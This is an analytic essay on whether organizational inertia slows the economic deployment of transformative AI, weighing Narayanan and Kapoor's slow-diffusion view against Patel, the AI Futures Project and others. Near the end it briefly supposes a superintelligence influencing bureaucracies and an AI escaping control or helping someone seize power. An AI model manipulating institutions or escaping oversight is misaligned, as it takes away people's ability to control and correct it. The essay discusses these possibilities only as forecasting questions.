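# Does organizational inertia meaningfully slow the deployment of transformative AI?

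## What the question asks

Organizational inertia is the tendency of established organizations to change how they work more slowly than the world around them. It matters to forecasts about artificial intelligence because a model that can do a job has little effect until somebody uses it, and most paid work happens inside organizations that already have staff, software, habits and chains of approval. If those organizations need decades to reorganize around AI, its largest effects could come long after the technology does. Forecasters can mostly ignore inertia if reorganizing takes only two years, or if AI's largest effects do not depend on established organizations.

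Part of the disagreement comes from people putting dates on different events.

### Three clocks

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, separates three stages. A capability exists once some AI system has it, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when widely used products or workflows include that capability. Societal transformation begins when AI measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states on a large scale. Sarma and colleagues point out that an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 and a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 may both be right, since they are forecasting different things.

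One can picture this as three clocks. A capability clock shows what AI can do, a deployment clock shows how much of that work organizations give it, and an adjustment clock shows how far laws, courts, schools and safety practices have caught up with the AI in use. The adjustment clock keeps running after RAND's final stage, because that stage marks when large effects begin rather than when anybody has coped with them.

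Adopting AI and governing it are separate processes, though people often merge them. *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* (2026), an essay in the magazine Noema, describes AI capability as advancing "far faster than the institutions built to govern, absorb or even understand" it. Slowness in one process may help with the other. If a country's firms adopt AI slowly, for example, the country may have longer to write rules for it.

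The deployment lag is the time between AI being able to do a kind of work and AI doing a large share of it. The words "a large share" carry most of the weight. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Productivity across American manufacturing, by contrast, rose only two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Sarma and colleagues cite both figures, and the two do not conflict, because sign-ups and reorganized production are different things to count. An insurer can buy every claims handler a chatbot subscription in a week and still have people decide every claim. (Diffusion is the broader word, for the spread of a technology's use across people, firms and sectors.)

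The lag is hard to measure even in principle. Benchmarks show performance on narrow tasks, so it may be unclear when a broad capability first existed. Expert surveys do not solve this problem. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, and the median date for the full automation of labor was 2116. The 69-year difference is a poor guide to how slowly organizations deploy AI. Sarma and colleagues at one point describe the later milestone as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but they also list the difference among the effects of question wording, which can shift the dates by decades.

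### Transformative AI and takeoff

The term "transformative AI" comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. A technology that reshapes a few industries, as online shopping did, falls well short of that. In *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser (2019) reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it.

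Karnofsky also gave a more detailed version, which an AI system could satisfy in any of several ways:

- It could do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology, which then becomes the main driver of such a transition.
- It could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the work that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages.
- It could be a technology centred on AI itself, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that is advanced enough to drive such a transition.

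The rough definition and the detailed one can be met at different times. The rough definition requires a transition in the world, while the detailed definition's item about jobs concerns what AI is *capable* of. A system could therefore meet that item on the day of its release, before any employer had changed anything. Karnofsky noted that neither definition strictly implies the other. Because the question of delay concerns AI's effects, "transformative AI" here means AI whose effects on the economy and society are comparable to those of the Industrial Revolution.

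"Takeoff" also has two meanings. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used it for the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond people in nearly every domain. He called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano measured takeoff by economic output instead. In his slow takeoff, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes him, world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The word "slow" is misleading here because doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with roughly 3 percent in recent decades.

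Tom Davidson, also writing for Open Philanthropy, named the two senses in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023). "Capabilities takeoff" is the speed at which AI improves around the human level, and "impact takeoff" is the speed at which its effect on some part of the world grows. He measured capabilities takeoff as the time from AI that *could* readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them, and guessed it would take about three years. He guessed that AI would take about ten years to go from actually doing 20 percent of the tasks to doing more than 95 percent, assuming developers manage to make AI act as people intend. He was not confident in either number, but they show how one forecaster can expect a quick capabilities takeoff and a much slower impact takeoff.

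If economic effects lag behind AI capabilities, AI companies could make enormous progress that outsiders barely see. Firms could also adopt modest improvements so quickly that the economy changes a great deal without any sudden jump in what AI can do.

### Two ways for an economy to change

Suppose an AI system can settle ordinary home insurance claims as well as a trained claims handler. An old insurer with two thousand handlers decides to rebuild its claims department around the system. It has to combine databases that earlier mergers left separate, decide who is responsible for a wrongful refusal, rewrite the limits on what can go out without a signature, and retrain or dismiss most of the department. After four years, AI settles most of its claims. This kind of change, in which an existing organization alters itself, is called adaptation.

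Now suppose the old insurer hands out chatbot subscriptions and otherwise carries on as before. A new company opens with forty staff and uses AI to settle claims from its first day. It pays within hours and charges less, and over ten years it takes most of the old insurer's customers. AI again settles most claims, even though the old insurer never reorganized. This is called selection, where the mix of organizations changes because some grow while others shrink.

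Sociologists have argued for half a century about whether populations of organizations change more because existing organizations adapt or because new ones replace them. Hannan and Freeman, in *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977), proposed selection as an alternative to the then dominant view that organizations adapt. Their article gave rise to the field of organizational ecology. Singh and Lumsden, in *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology* (1990), summarize the field's classical position that organizations face strong inertial pressures once founded, and that populations of them change largely through foundings and deaths.

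For AI, the distinction means that incumbents' inertia delays deployment across the economy only to the extent that entrants fail to make up the difference. Young organizations fail more often than old ones, a pattern researchers call the liability of newness. Singh and Lumsden trace it partly to staff having to learn new roles together and partly to competition from rivals whose customers already know them. If the hypothetical newcomer ran out of money in its third year, the old insurer's slowness would matter a good deal.

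### Inertia and the other brakes

Say that five years have passed since AI could supposedly settle claims, and it settles 5 percent of them. That figure is compatible with several quite different explanations:

- The insurance regulator has not approved automated refusals, or nobody knows who is liable for a bad one.
- Somebody still has to climb a ladder and look at the roof, and no affordable robot can. Or the data centers to run the system at that scale do not exist yet.
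- The system does well in demonstrations but misreads one photograph of water damage in ten. In that case the capability was never really there, and the deployment lag has not begun.
- Running the system and checking its output costs more than the handlers' wages.

Inertia is the explanation when the system works, is legal and would save money, but the insurer still handles claims the old way. *Organizational Ecology*, a summary of the theory, lists some of the usual causes: money sunk in existing assets, decision makers with limited information, and a settled balance of power inside the organization. An insurer has at least two of these if it has a new computer system to pay off and a claims director who would lose most of her department.

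Government restrictions and inadequate AI capability can also slow deployment. In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI developer Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models, and within hours, Noema recounts, the company had disabled them for every customer. Customers' internal habits played no part in that loss of access. In a randomized trial by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, experienced open-source developers were 19 percent slower with the AI coding tools of early 2025 than without them, although they believed the tools had sped them up by 20 percent. A software firm that held back from those tools at the time may have done so because it judged them correctly, not because of inertia.

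Forecasts of slow adoption usually combine several causes of delay. Davidson gives three reasons for his ten-year figure: the usual lag in adopting new technologies, resistance from workers and organizations that AI would replace, and caution about letting AI make important decisions. Organizational inertia accounts for some of the usual lag and perhaps some of the resistance. Caution is a separate cause, since people may keep AI from running a government even if every department could reorganize quickly.

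In practice, inertia can be hard to separate from regulation. A manager who does not want to change can blame the regulator, and an old rule may survive because incumbents lobby for it. The most useful comparison is between old and new firms that face the same rules and prices and can buy the same models. If only the new firms give AI most of the work, inertia is a plausible cause. If neither group does, the cause is probably something else.

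The cause of a delay matters because better AI affects some causes more than others. A stronger model will stop misreading photographs, and cheaper computing will solve the problem of running costs. Neither will by itself get a regulator to act or build a power station. One of the main disputes is whether more capable AI also reduces organizational inertia.

### What would count as meaningfully slow

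Almost any delay counts as slow by some standard, but a delay is meaningful for forecasts and policy only if it meets three conditions.

To be meaningful, the delay has to be long compared with the pace of AI progress. METR measures that pace by the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete on its own half the time, where length is the time a human would need. Sarma and colleagues report that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, with signs of a faster rate toward the end. At the seven-month rate, tasks would become about 35 times longer during a three-year lag. A six-month lag covers less than one doubling and would hardly show in a forecast.

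To be meaningful, the delay also has to affect the uses of AI that matter most. If the main concern is how many office jobs AI takes over, the habits of insurers, banks and hospitals are central. If it is a new weapon, or AI that speeds up AI research, a handful of organizations may be enough to determine the outcome, however slowly the rest of the economy adopts AI. A twenty-year lag in claims handling would be long enough to count, but we could infer little from it about those cases.

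Finally, the delay has to last longer than institutions take to respond. If a legislature needs four years to get from a first bill to a working inspectorate, a three-year delay is too short, while a ten-year delay is long enough, provided the legislature starts in time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favors transparency laws first and stricter rules once those laws have produced evidence. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* objects that governments move slowly, while Amodei himself estimates that powerful AI is one or two years away. However, his estimate is for when powerful AI will be developed, and deployment may take longer. The time left to respond also depends on which dangers arise only after deployment.

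Some forecasters think organizations will adopt AI so slowly that economic transformation arrives in the 2040s or later, even if the technology is ready much sooner. Their opponents expect capable AI to remove the obstacles to its own use, or new firms built around AI to take the incumbents' customers. Others think the decisive events will happen inside AI laboratories, where the habits of ordinary companies matter little.

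## The case that organizations set the pace

The best-known argument for a long deployment lag is in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would take decades to transform the economy and society. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They chose the word to oppose the picture of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

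Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing quickly, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough is evidence about their prediction. People often assume that the prediction depends on AI research slowing down. When interest in the essay surged in 2025 after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that these new sympathizers might have misunderstood it.

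### Four stages

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from the laboratory to the economy into four stages. For the insurer, the first stage is invention, in which researchers develop a model that can read a claim and a photograph of the damage. In the innovation stage, a software company builds a claims product around the model. In early adoption, some handlers start using the product and learn where it goes wrong. In adaptation, the insurer changes its departments, signing limits and hiring, and lawmakers settle who is liable for a mistake. The last two stages together make up diffusion.

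Narayanan, in conference slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, gave each stage its own measure and its own speed limits, among them these:

| Stage | Measure of progress | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | Trials of whether a product helps professionals | Models can do things that they cannot do reliably |
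| Early adoption | Surveys of use | People need time to learn |
| Adaptation | Economic indicators | Organizations, laws and norms have to change |

A measure of one stage is a poor guide to the others. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10 percent of people taking the bar exam. That score measures invention, and it is weak evidence of whether AI can practice law, because a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions.

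Innovation is slow where mistakes have serious consequences. The program AlphaZero became better than any human at chess by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving allowed more driving, which produced more data. That loop took more than two decades because developers could scale up each round only as far as safety allowed.

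The essay's claims about innovation have held up worst. The "bitter lesson" of AI research is that general methods with enough computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that this had "never been even close to true" of building products, which still took a great deal of hand-written code. oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), replies that this claim proved false within a year, and reports that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had written about 90 percent of its own code. Cheap software should shorten the innovation stage considerably, but an insurer that gets its claims product sooner still has to reorganize around it.

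Narayanan and Kapoor measure early adoption by hours of use as well as number of users. A survey found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it was part of only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. The estimated gain in labor productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI made an hour of assisted work about 25 percent more productive. ChatGPT's user growth also slowed after an early rush, and it apparently took another year to go from 100 million users to 200 million. These figures are too old to show how much people use AI at the end of 2026, but the method is still sound. It explains the guide's slogan that "deployment is not diffusion", where deployment means only making a capability available, which can happen overnight.

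The forecast depends most on adaptation. Much of an organization's knowledge is tacit, meaning nobody has written it down, so a model cannot learn it by reading. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that AI products will have to improve through use in each sector, and for complex tasks perhaps in each organization. Firms may refuse to give AI companies the data this requires. Some reforms also require many parties to act together. The guide's example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. Earlier software has already sped up many workflows, so the step that AI improves is often not the bottleneck.

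Organizational inertia is only part of this. Tacit knowledge would slow even an eager manager, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that factory owners were slow to gain from electricity partly because it saved them little until they redesigned their factories. Their estimate of "decades" comes from an analogy with electricity, computers and the internet rather than from adding up how long each obstacle should take, so it depends on how well that analogy holds.

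### The sepsis predictor

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest lags where errors can seriously hurt people. In earlier work they collected about 50 cases where machine learning was used to predict people's behavior or outcomes and make decisions about them, such as criminal risk scoring and screening for child maltreatment. Most used decades-old types of simple statistical model, and none used transformers, the design behind today's language models. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, because testers struggle to anticipate how a complicated model will behave in every setting where people might use it.

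Their main example is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a severe inflammatory response to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in a hospital has it, so an early warning would be valuable. The software company Epic Systems sold hospitals a model that scored each patient's risk. According to Epic's information sheet, if the model scored one patient with sepsis and one without, it would give the patient with sepsis the higher score at least 76 percent of the time. Outside researchers put the figure at 63 percent, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

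In hospitals, the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors prescribe antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, so this input is an excellent predictor in old records, but a warning that comes after the prescription is of little use. A later study gave the model only data from before patients had received tests or treatment, and its accuracy was no better than chance (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions*, 2024).

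This example is poor evidence that adoption is slow, although it is good evidence that testing is hard. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* counts 170 hospitals and care providers that had installed the tool since 2017, although the Food and Drug Administration did not have to review it first. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that more than half of American hospitals have it. So hospitals adopted the model widely before they had good evidence that it worked. Since the model could not do the job, the deployment lag as defined here had not begun. Malcom's article does support the idea that each organization has to learn for itself, since the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses at once.

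The second version of the model is a better test because it is more accurate. In a 2026 validation at several centers, it scored 0.82 to 0.92 on the standard measure of how well a model separates sick patients from healthy ones, where 0.5 is guessing. *The Adoption Gap as architecture, not Behavior* includes that validation among 12 cases and argues that accurate models still fail when hospitals don't settle who decides how to respond to an alert and who is accountable for the result. Clinicians then acknowledge alerts only to dismiss them, and work around the system. This is much closer to organizational inertia than the first version's failure was.

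Medicine more broadly fits the forecast so far. Reiter (2026) observes in *AI for Healthcare* that medical models seem to be getting much better, with little visible effect on patient outcomes or costs.

### The November 2026 restatement

AI capabilities improved a great deal in the year and a half after the original essay. Narayanan and Kapoor kept their forecast, and the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani joined them in restating it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a non-profit research organization, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), and gave it four theses:

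- Advanced AI is a transformative general-purpose technology that could bring broad benefits.
- The speed of human and organizational change will limit the pace of transformation more than progress in capabilities will.
- Existing institutions are an important source of stability, but they need serious reform.
- Society needs many defenses against AI's risks. Aligning the models is only one of them, and resilience, the ability to cope with unexpected developments, is the most neglected.

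They also say outright that they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly.

The "missing quadrant" is the place on a chart for people who take seriously both AI's potential and the obstacles to its effects. Kapoor and colleagues think many AI chief executives see only the potential and expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. Others see the obstacles, including organizational inertia, but treat existing professions and rules as fixed. For example, if someone predicts that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, a defender of existing institutions may correctly reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues would also ask whether drug testing could be made faster, for instance by doing more of it in computer simulations.

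They expect organizations to adopt AI slowly, and they have mixed views about this delay. Slowing the pace of change, they write, "can buy valuable time to shape technology's impacts". But they often want organizations to move faster, and they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers and bans on legal advice from AI.

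### What would count against it

The core of the view is hard to test. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reduce it to the claim that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, at the end of a long causal chain, and they admit that many readers find this almost tautological. A forecast of "decades" also takes decades to check. And because they want institutions to adapt faster, they might count it as a successful reform if a country halved the length of its drug trials, while their critics might take it as evidence that the forecast had failed.

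Some of their predictions are more specific. When the team behind AI 2027, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, asked them what 2027 would look like, they said it would be much like 2025. They also predict that AI will continue to spread slowly in high-consequence tasks. In April 2025 they said they had seen no rapid adoption in such tasks, even where there was no regulation. Their own sepsis example comes close to being a counterexample, although that tool only raised alerts and left the treatment to clinicians.

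The view that organizations set the pace would face strong contrary evidence if hospitals handed diagnosis over to a new AI system within a year or two of it becoming reliable, or if productivity jumped across the economy soon after AI capabilities did. A record benchmark score or another hundred million people opening chatbot accounts would not count as evidence against it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If either prediction turns out to be wrong, that will weaken their argument against superintelligence more than their argument about the pace of adoption.

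### The objection from self-improvement

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, said in a long response to the original essay that he was surprised it barely mentioned recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. He considers this a crux of the disagreement. If self-improvement works, AI could become far more capable inside a laboratory while hospitals and insurers are still adopting much older models, and the history of electricity might be of little use for predicting what happens next.

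In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that self-improvement will not lead to superintelligence, because the bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI are outside the system and a better technical design cannot remove them. This reply is good when the bottleneck is a clinical trial or an airspace authority, but weaker when it is a shortage of skilled people to join up databases or rewrite procedures, since a more capable AI might do that work.

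The reply also applies only to effects that depend on organizations adopting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves noted, in a May 2026 response to the journalist Derek Thompson, that an attacker can do harm without going through slow organizational adoption. Their optimism about misuse therefore rests on a separate argument, that society can strengthen its defenses.

They concede in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement. The first question on STABL's research agenda is now how to measure progress toward self-improvement. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones, and their first tests suggest that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research.

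## The case that the delay will shrink, be bypassed or not matter

Opponents of the slow-adoption forecast have three separate arguments, and evidence against one may leave the others standing.

### AI that joins like a new employee

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, calls the appeal to slow diffusion "cope", an excuse for not admitting that the models lack abilities most jobs require. He argues that if AI worked like a human employee, firms would find it easier to take on than a person. It could read a company's messages and shared files in minutes and absorb whatever the company's other AI workers had learned. It would also be less risky to hire, because employers struggle to tell good applicants from bad ones but would know what to expect from a new copy of a proven model. Companies hire people all the time despite these difficulties, so Patel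 sees no reason for them to hold back from something easier.

He borrows a comparison from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. New technologies may take a long time to enter an economy, but skilled and enterprising immigrants do it almost at once, and Byrnes expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) to be able to do whatever they do. Byrnes (2025), in *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, defines AGI as a bundle of chips, algorithms and perhaps remotely operated robots that can do on its own what ambitious adults do, including founding companies and learning new skills. He said that no such system existed yet, so the way firms use chatbots cannot refute his comparison. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor take the opposite view that AGI would not be a shock to the economy, because diffusion takes decades.

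Patel does not expect a quick transformation either. He thinks AI may need another five to ten years to learn on the job as well as people do. He expects AI that could fully automate 95 percent of knowledge work, his definition of AGI, within a decade or two. He and Narayanan and Kapoor therefore predict much the same thing for the next few years, but they disagree about why change will be slow and what will happen once AI can learn a job.

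A biologist told Patel that her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table replied that anybody could train a model for that. Patel objects that nobody will find it worthwhile to build a training process for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, then another for the next small task, whereas a person just learns each one. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this kind of unwritten local knowledge as a reason adoption takes long, but Patel considers the inability to acquire it a defect in the AI, which a better model could fix.

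The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, makes a similar argument about self-driving cars. Narayanan and Kapoor say the cars took two decades to improve because of safety. The project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some of them passably after ten or twenty hours, and concludes that the cars improved slowly because AI learned so little from each mile. This probably explains the slow learning, but it is a less convincing explanation for slow release. Driving software justifies more testing before release than a teenager does before getting a license, because one update can put thousands of identical drivers on the road.

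The comparison with immigrants has a similar weakness. An immigrant accountant usually takes a job that already exists. Her employer has a standard contract, a manager with time for her, and a fair idea of who pays if she makes a mistake. Somebody has to work these things out for an AI accountant, at least the first time. Immigrants can also be slow to enter an economy, as when a foreign surgeon spends years requalifying. Some of these obstacles are legal rather than organizational, but greater intelligence doesn't remove them.

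In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, from February 2026, Amodei resisted the word "cope". He expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, though "not infinitely fast", and gave the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He said start-ups adopt such products many months before large companies do, even though developers at both can install them equally easily, because at a large company lawyers and security staff have to approve the purchase, and leaders have to justify spending perhaps $50 million and explain the plan to the managers two levels down who will roll it out to 3,000 developers.

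This comparison comes close to isolating inertia, because old and new firms are buying the same product. The difference is real, but Amodei puts it at months. He has an interest in describing demand as strong, though he also sees the orders. He guessed that getting from what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" to trillions of dollars in revenue would take one or two years, and said he could stretch to five.

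Amodei also doubts that AI needs to learn on the job as people do. A coding agent can read in one session what a new engineer would take six months to absorb. Patel answered that programming is unusual because the code records most of what a newcomer needs to know. If Patel is right, fast adoption among programmers is a poor guide to adoption in claims handling, where the reasons for a decision may exist only in somebody's memory.

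### What slow adoption can prove

Patel argues that capable AI would spread quickly, and he concluded from the slow spread of the 2025 models that they were not yet capable. In an earlier essay he had written that "too stodgy" management was not the reason large companies were failing to transform their work.

The inference is valid, but it depends entirely on the premise that firms adopt capable AI quickly, which is the point in dispute. Suppose two people both see a 50 percent chance that current models can do most office work, and both are sure that incapable models would spread slowly. The first gives only a 10 percent chance that firms would be slow to adopt capable models. After seeing slow adoption, she should lower her estimate that the models are capable from 50 percent to about 9 percent. The second thinks firms are slow with nearly everything and puts that chance at 90 percent,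 so the same evidence should lower his estimate only to about 47 percent.

Patel's evidence from revenue has the same limitation. He also overstated the gap when he wrote that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year and that AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude too low. Amodei put Anthropic's annualized revenue alone at about $10 billion at the start of 2026, roughly a five-thousandth of the $50 trillion that Patel gave in the interview for all wages. More importantly, revenue depends on price as well as on how much work AI does. If competition drove the price of AI work down to a hundredth of human wages, AI could do all knowledge work for a few hundred billion dollars a year.

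Some employers also don't use AI abilities that already exist. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten described a job close to the public sector that consisted mostly of writing. The employer blocked ordinary language models and provided a basic chatbot that could not act as an agent. While working from home one day, the commenter used Claude on a personal laptop to look at some public data and saved about 30 minutes. This is a single anecdote, and the employer may have had good security reasons, but a better model would not have helped anybody at that office.

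Patel also looks for AI that fits the jobs people already have. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, replies that even without further progress, people would learn to build around what models can do rather than give up when a model doesn't fit a "human-shaped" hole. Another respondent, Rohit, asks whether large economic effects require humanlike labor or only a sufficiently different workflow. On their view, a model could be useless as a drop-in employee and still be very valuable to a firm that reorganized. Slow adoption would then be evidence that few firms had reorganized.

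The strongest point in Patel's argument is that an AI worker that fits an existing job needs no reorganization, but this may also limit the gains. Suppose a home insurance claim takes 30 days to settle, including three hours of a handler's work. If an AI handler does that work in three minutes, the insurer saves the wages, but the customer still waits almost 30 days, because the file spends most of its time in queues for an inspection, a second signature and the weekly payment run. To pay the customer the same afternoon, the insurer has to redesign the process and decide whether a machine may give the second signature.

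Wage savings across the economy could be transformative even if not every firm redesigned its work. But Patel's argument still depends on managers putting AI into jobs that people hold now, and organizational inertia affects that decision too.

### New firms instead of old ones

Proponents of the bypass argument accept that incumbents are slow, but expect agent-native firms to take their business. In these firms, AI agents do most of the operating work, and people mainly direct and check it.

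Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, makes a careful version of the argument in a passage that Thoresson (2025) quotes in *AI's Uneven Arrival*. Thompson thinks the most important customers for AI agents will mainly be new companies. He expects traditional companies to struggle because an agent that replaces a person needs knowledge that the organization never wrote down, and he says a real AI takeover of established enterprises "will likely take years". He makes an exception for wholesale job replacement of the kind that came with mainframe computers. Patel expects AGI to make roughly this kind of replacement possible.

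Systems Optimist's *How Blank is your Sheet?* goes further and argues that old firms may never catch up with AI-native ones, because their legacy software, their dependence on vendors and compliance rules written for human decision-makers are partly permanent. It cites Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, as saying that founders who build AI-native companies now are living in 2028. BCG's *Why CEOs Need to Prepare for AI-Only Rivals* describes a firm with an AI chief executive and no human employees, though it says the idea is still conceptual. Tan invests in start-ups and BCG sells advice to worried incumbents, so both profit if people believe these claims.

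The most developed account of why such firms would win is Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like*, written with the economic forecasters Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. Patel gives it only a 25 percent chance of being roughly right. The essay takes up the writer Gwern Branwen's question of why exceptional companies don't clone themselves and take over every market. Gwern's answer is that companies consist of people, who can't be copied. Competition removes bad firms, but a good firm can't pass its culture and skill on to a thousand new ones. If the staff were software, an owner could copy a whole successful team, try variations and keep the best. Selection would then work much faster than it has among human organizations.

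But Patel's main example is Google, with AI copies of its chief executive replacing 30,000 middle managers. Any automated firm would have the advantages of copying staff, including an old company that managed to automate. Patel also expects data and intellectual property to become more valuable once labor is trivial to copy. In his example, General Motors could hire away as many engineers as it liked and still lack Tesla's driving model and the millions of hours of driving data behind it. This protects companies that already have the data, which are often incumbents.

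Bypassing incumbents shortens the deployment lag only if agent-native firms do the work substantially better or more cheaply, incumbents cannot copy them in time, and the new firms grow large quickly. Proponents mostly argue for the first two conditions, but the third is hard to meet. If entrants hold 20 percent of a market and AI does 90 percent of their work but only 10 percent of the incumbents' work, AI does 26 percent of the work in that market. For AI to do half the work without any change by the incumbents, entrants would need half the market. An entrant that starts with 0.1 percent of the market and doubles its share every year would take nine years to reach that size.

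How fast a new firm grows often depends on things that AI doesn't supply. A new home insurer needs a license in each place where it operates and enough capital to pay claims after a bad storm, and the capital required rises with the number of policies it sells. Customers have to believe that it will still exist when they need to make a claim, and many of them think about switching only once a year. Most of the compliance rules that Systems Optimist counts as a handicap of old firms would also bind new ones.

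Even Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups, calls the case for incumbents partly correct in *The Incumbents Are Coming*. The case is that companies have an advantage over start-ups if they own "systems of record", the databases where a business keeps its customers, orders or accounts. Agents need those data and permission to act on them, and the owner can charge for access or offer its own agent.

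In the comments on his essay about economists, Byrnes responds to the worry that large firms become bureaucratic. He says that if one producer becomes inefficient, several others will undercut it, unless it has a key patent or abuses its market power. That's hard to dispute over a long enough period, but it leaves open how long the undercutting takes, which we would need to know to forecast the deployment lag.

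The bypass argument is also in tension with Patel's. If AI can learn an incumbent's unwritten habits as easily as a good new hire can, the incumbent loses the handicap that Thompson's argument depends on. New firms have their greatest advantage while AI is good enough to build a company around but not good enough to learn how an old one works. That period might be short. Threatened incumbents may also adapt or buy the new firms, in which case AI spreads without the new firms displacing them.

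### Inside the laboratories

The AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor look at the wrong adopters. Hospitals choosing a sepsis model are among the most cautious organizations there are, and in its view the most aggressive adopters determine the pace. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their institutions having decided anything. (A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan has adopted AI, but the hospital works as it did before.)

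Its main argument depends on even fewer adopters, since most of its case for AI's importance involves AI developers, the government and the military. It starts with developers, who face little regulation, are naturally skilled at using AI, and already use their latest models in their own work. The AI Futures Project expects recursive self-improvement to begin at these developers within two to ten years of its essay, and to lead to superintelligence fairly soon afterwards. It concedes that industry has more barriers, particularly where firms need robots and refitted factories, but argues that a superintelligence could help with those, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

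Up to the point where superintelligence exists, this argument is about takeoff in capability, so slow adoption by insurers would be no evidence against it, and a productivity boom would be little evidence for it. But the last step, cutting red tape, requires changing organizations. Proponents therefore still need something like Patel's claim that sufficiently capable AI overcomes the obstacles to its own use if they are forecasting an economic takeoff, but not if their concern is an AI that escapes control or helps somebody seize power.

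Writers disagree about how far AI research can advance without contact with the outside world. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* observes that AI 2027 depicts superintelligence emerging in relative isolation, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect research to advance through real use. Patel is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor. He expects the main improvements beyond AGI to come from agents that do jobs and bring back what they learn, and he finds it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn will work out how to build AGI. Besiroglu, in an interview with Patel, compares talk of an "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion, because physical power increased enormously but much else had to change with it.

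A laboratory also depends on slower organizations for revenue. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic has to commit to data centers a year or two ahead. If he bought a trillion dollars' worth of computing a year for the end of 2027 and revenue growth came a year late, the company would go bankrupt, so he buys less. Slow customers can therefore reduce the computing available for research, though investors may cover part of the shortfall if they expect the revenue to arrive eventually.

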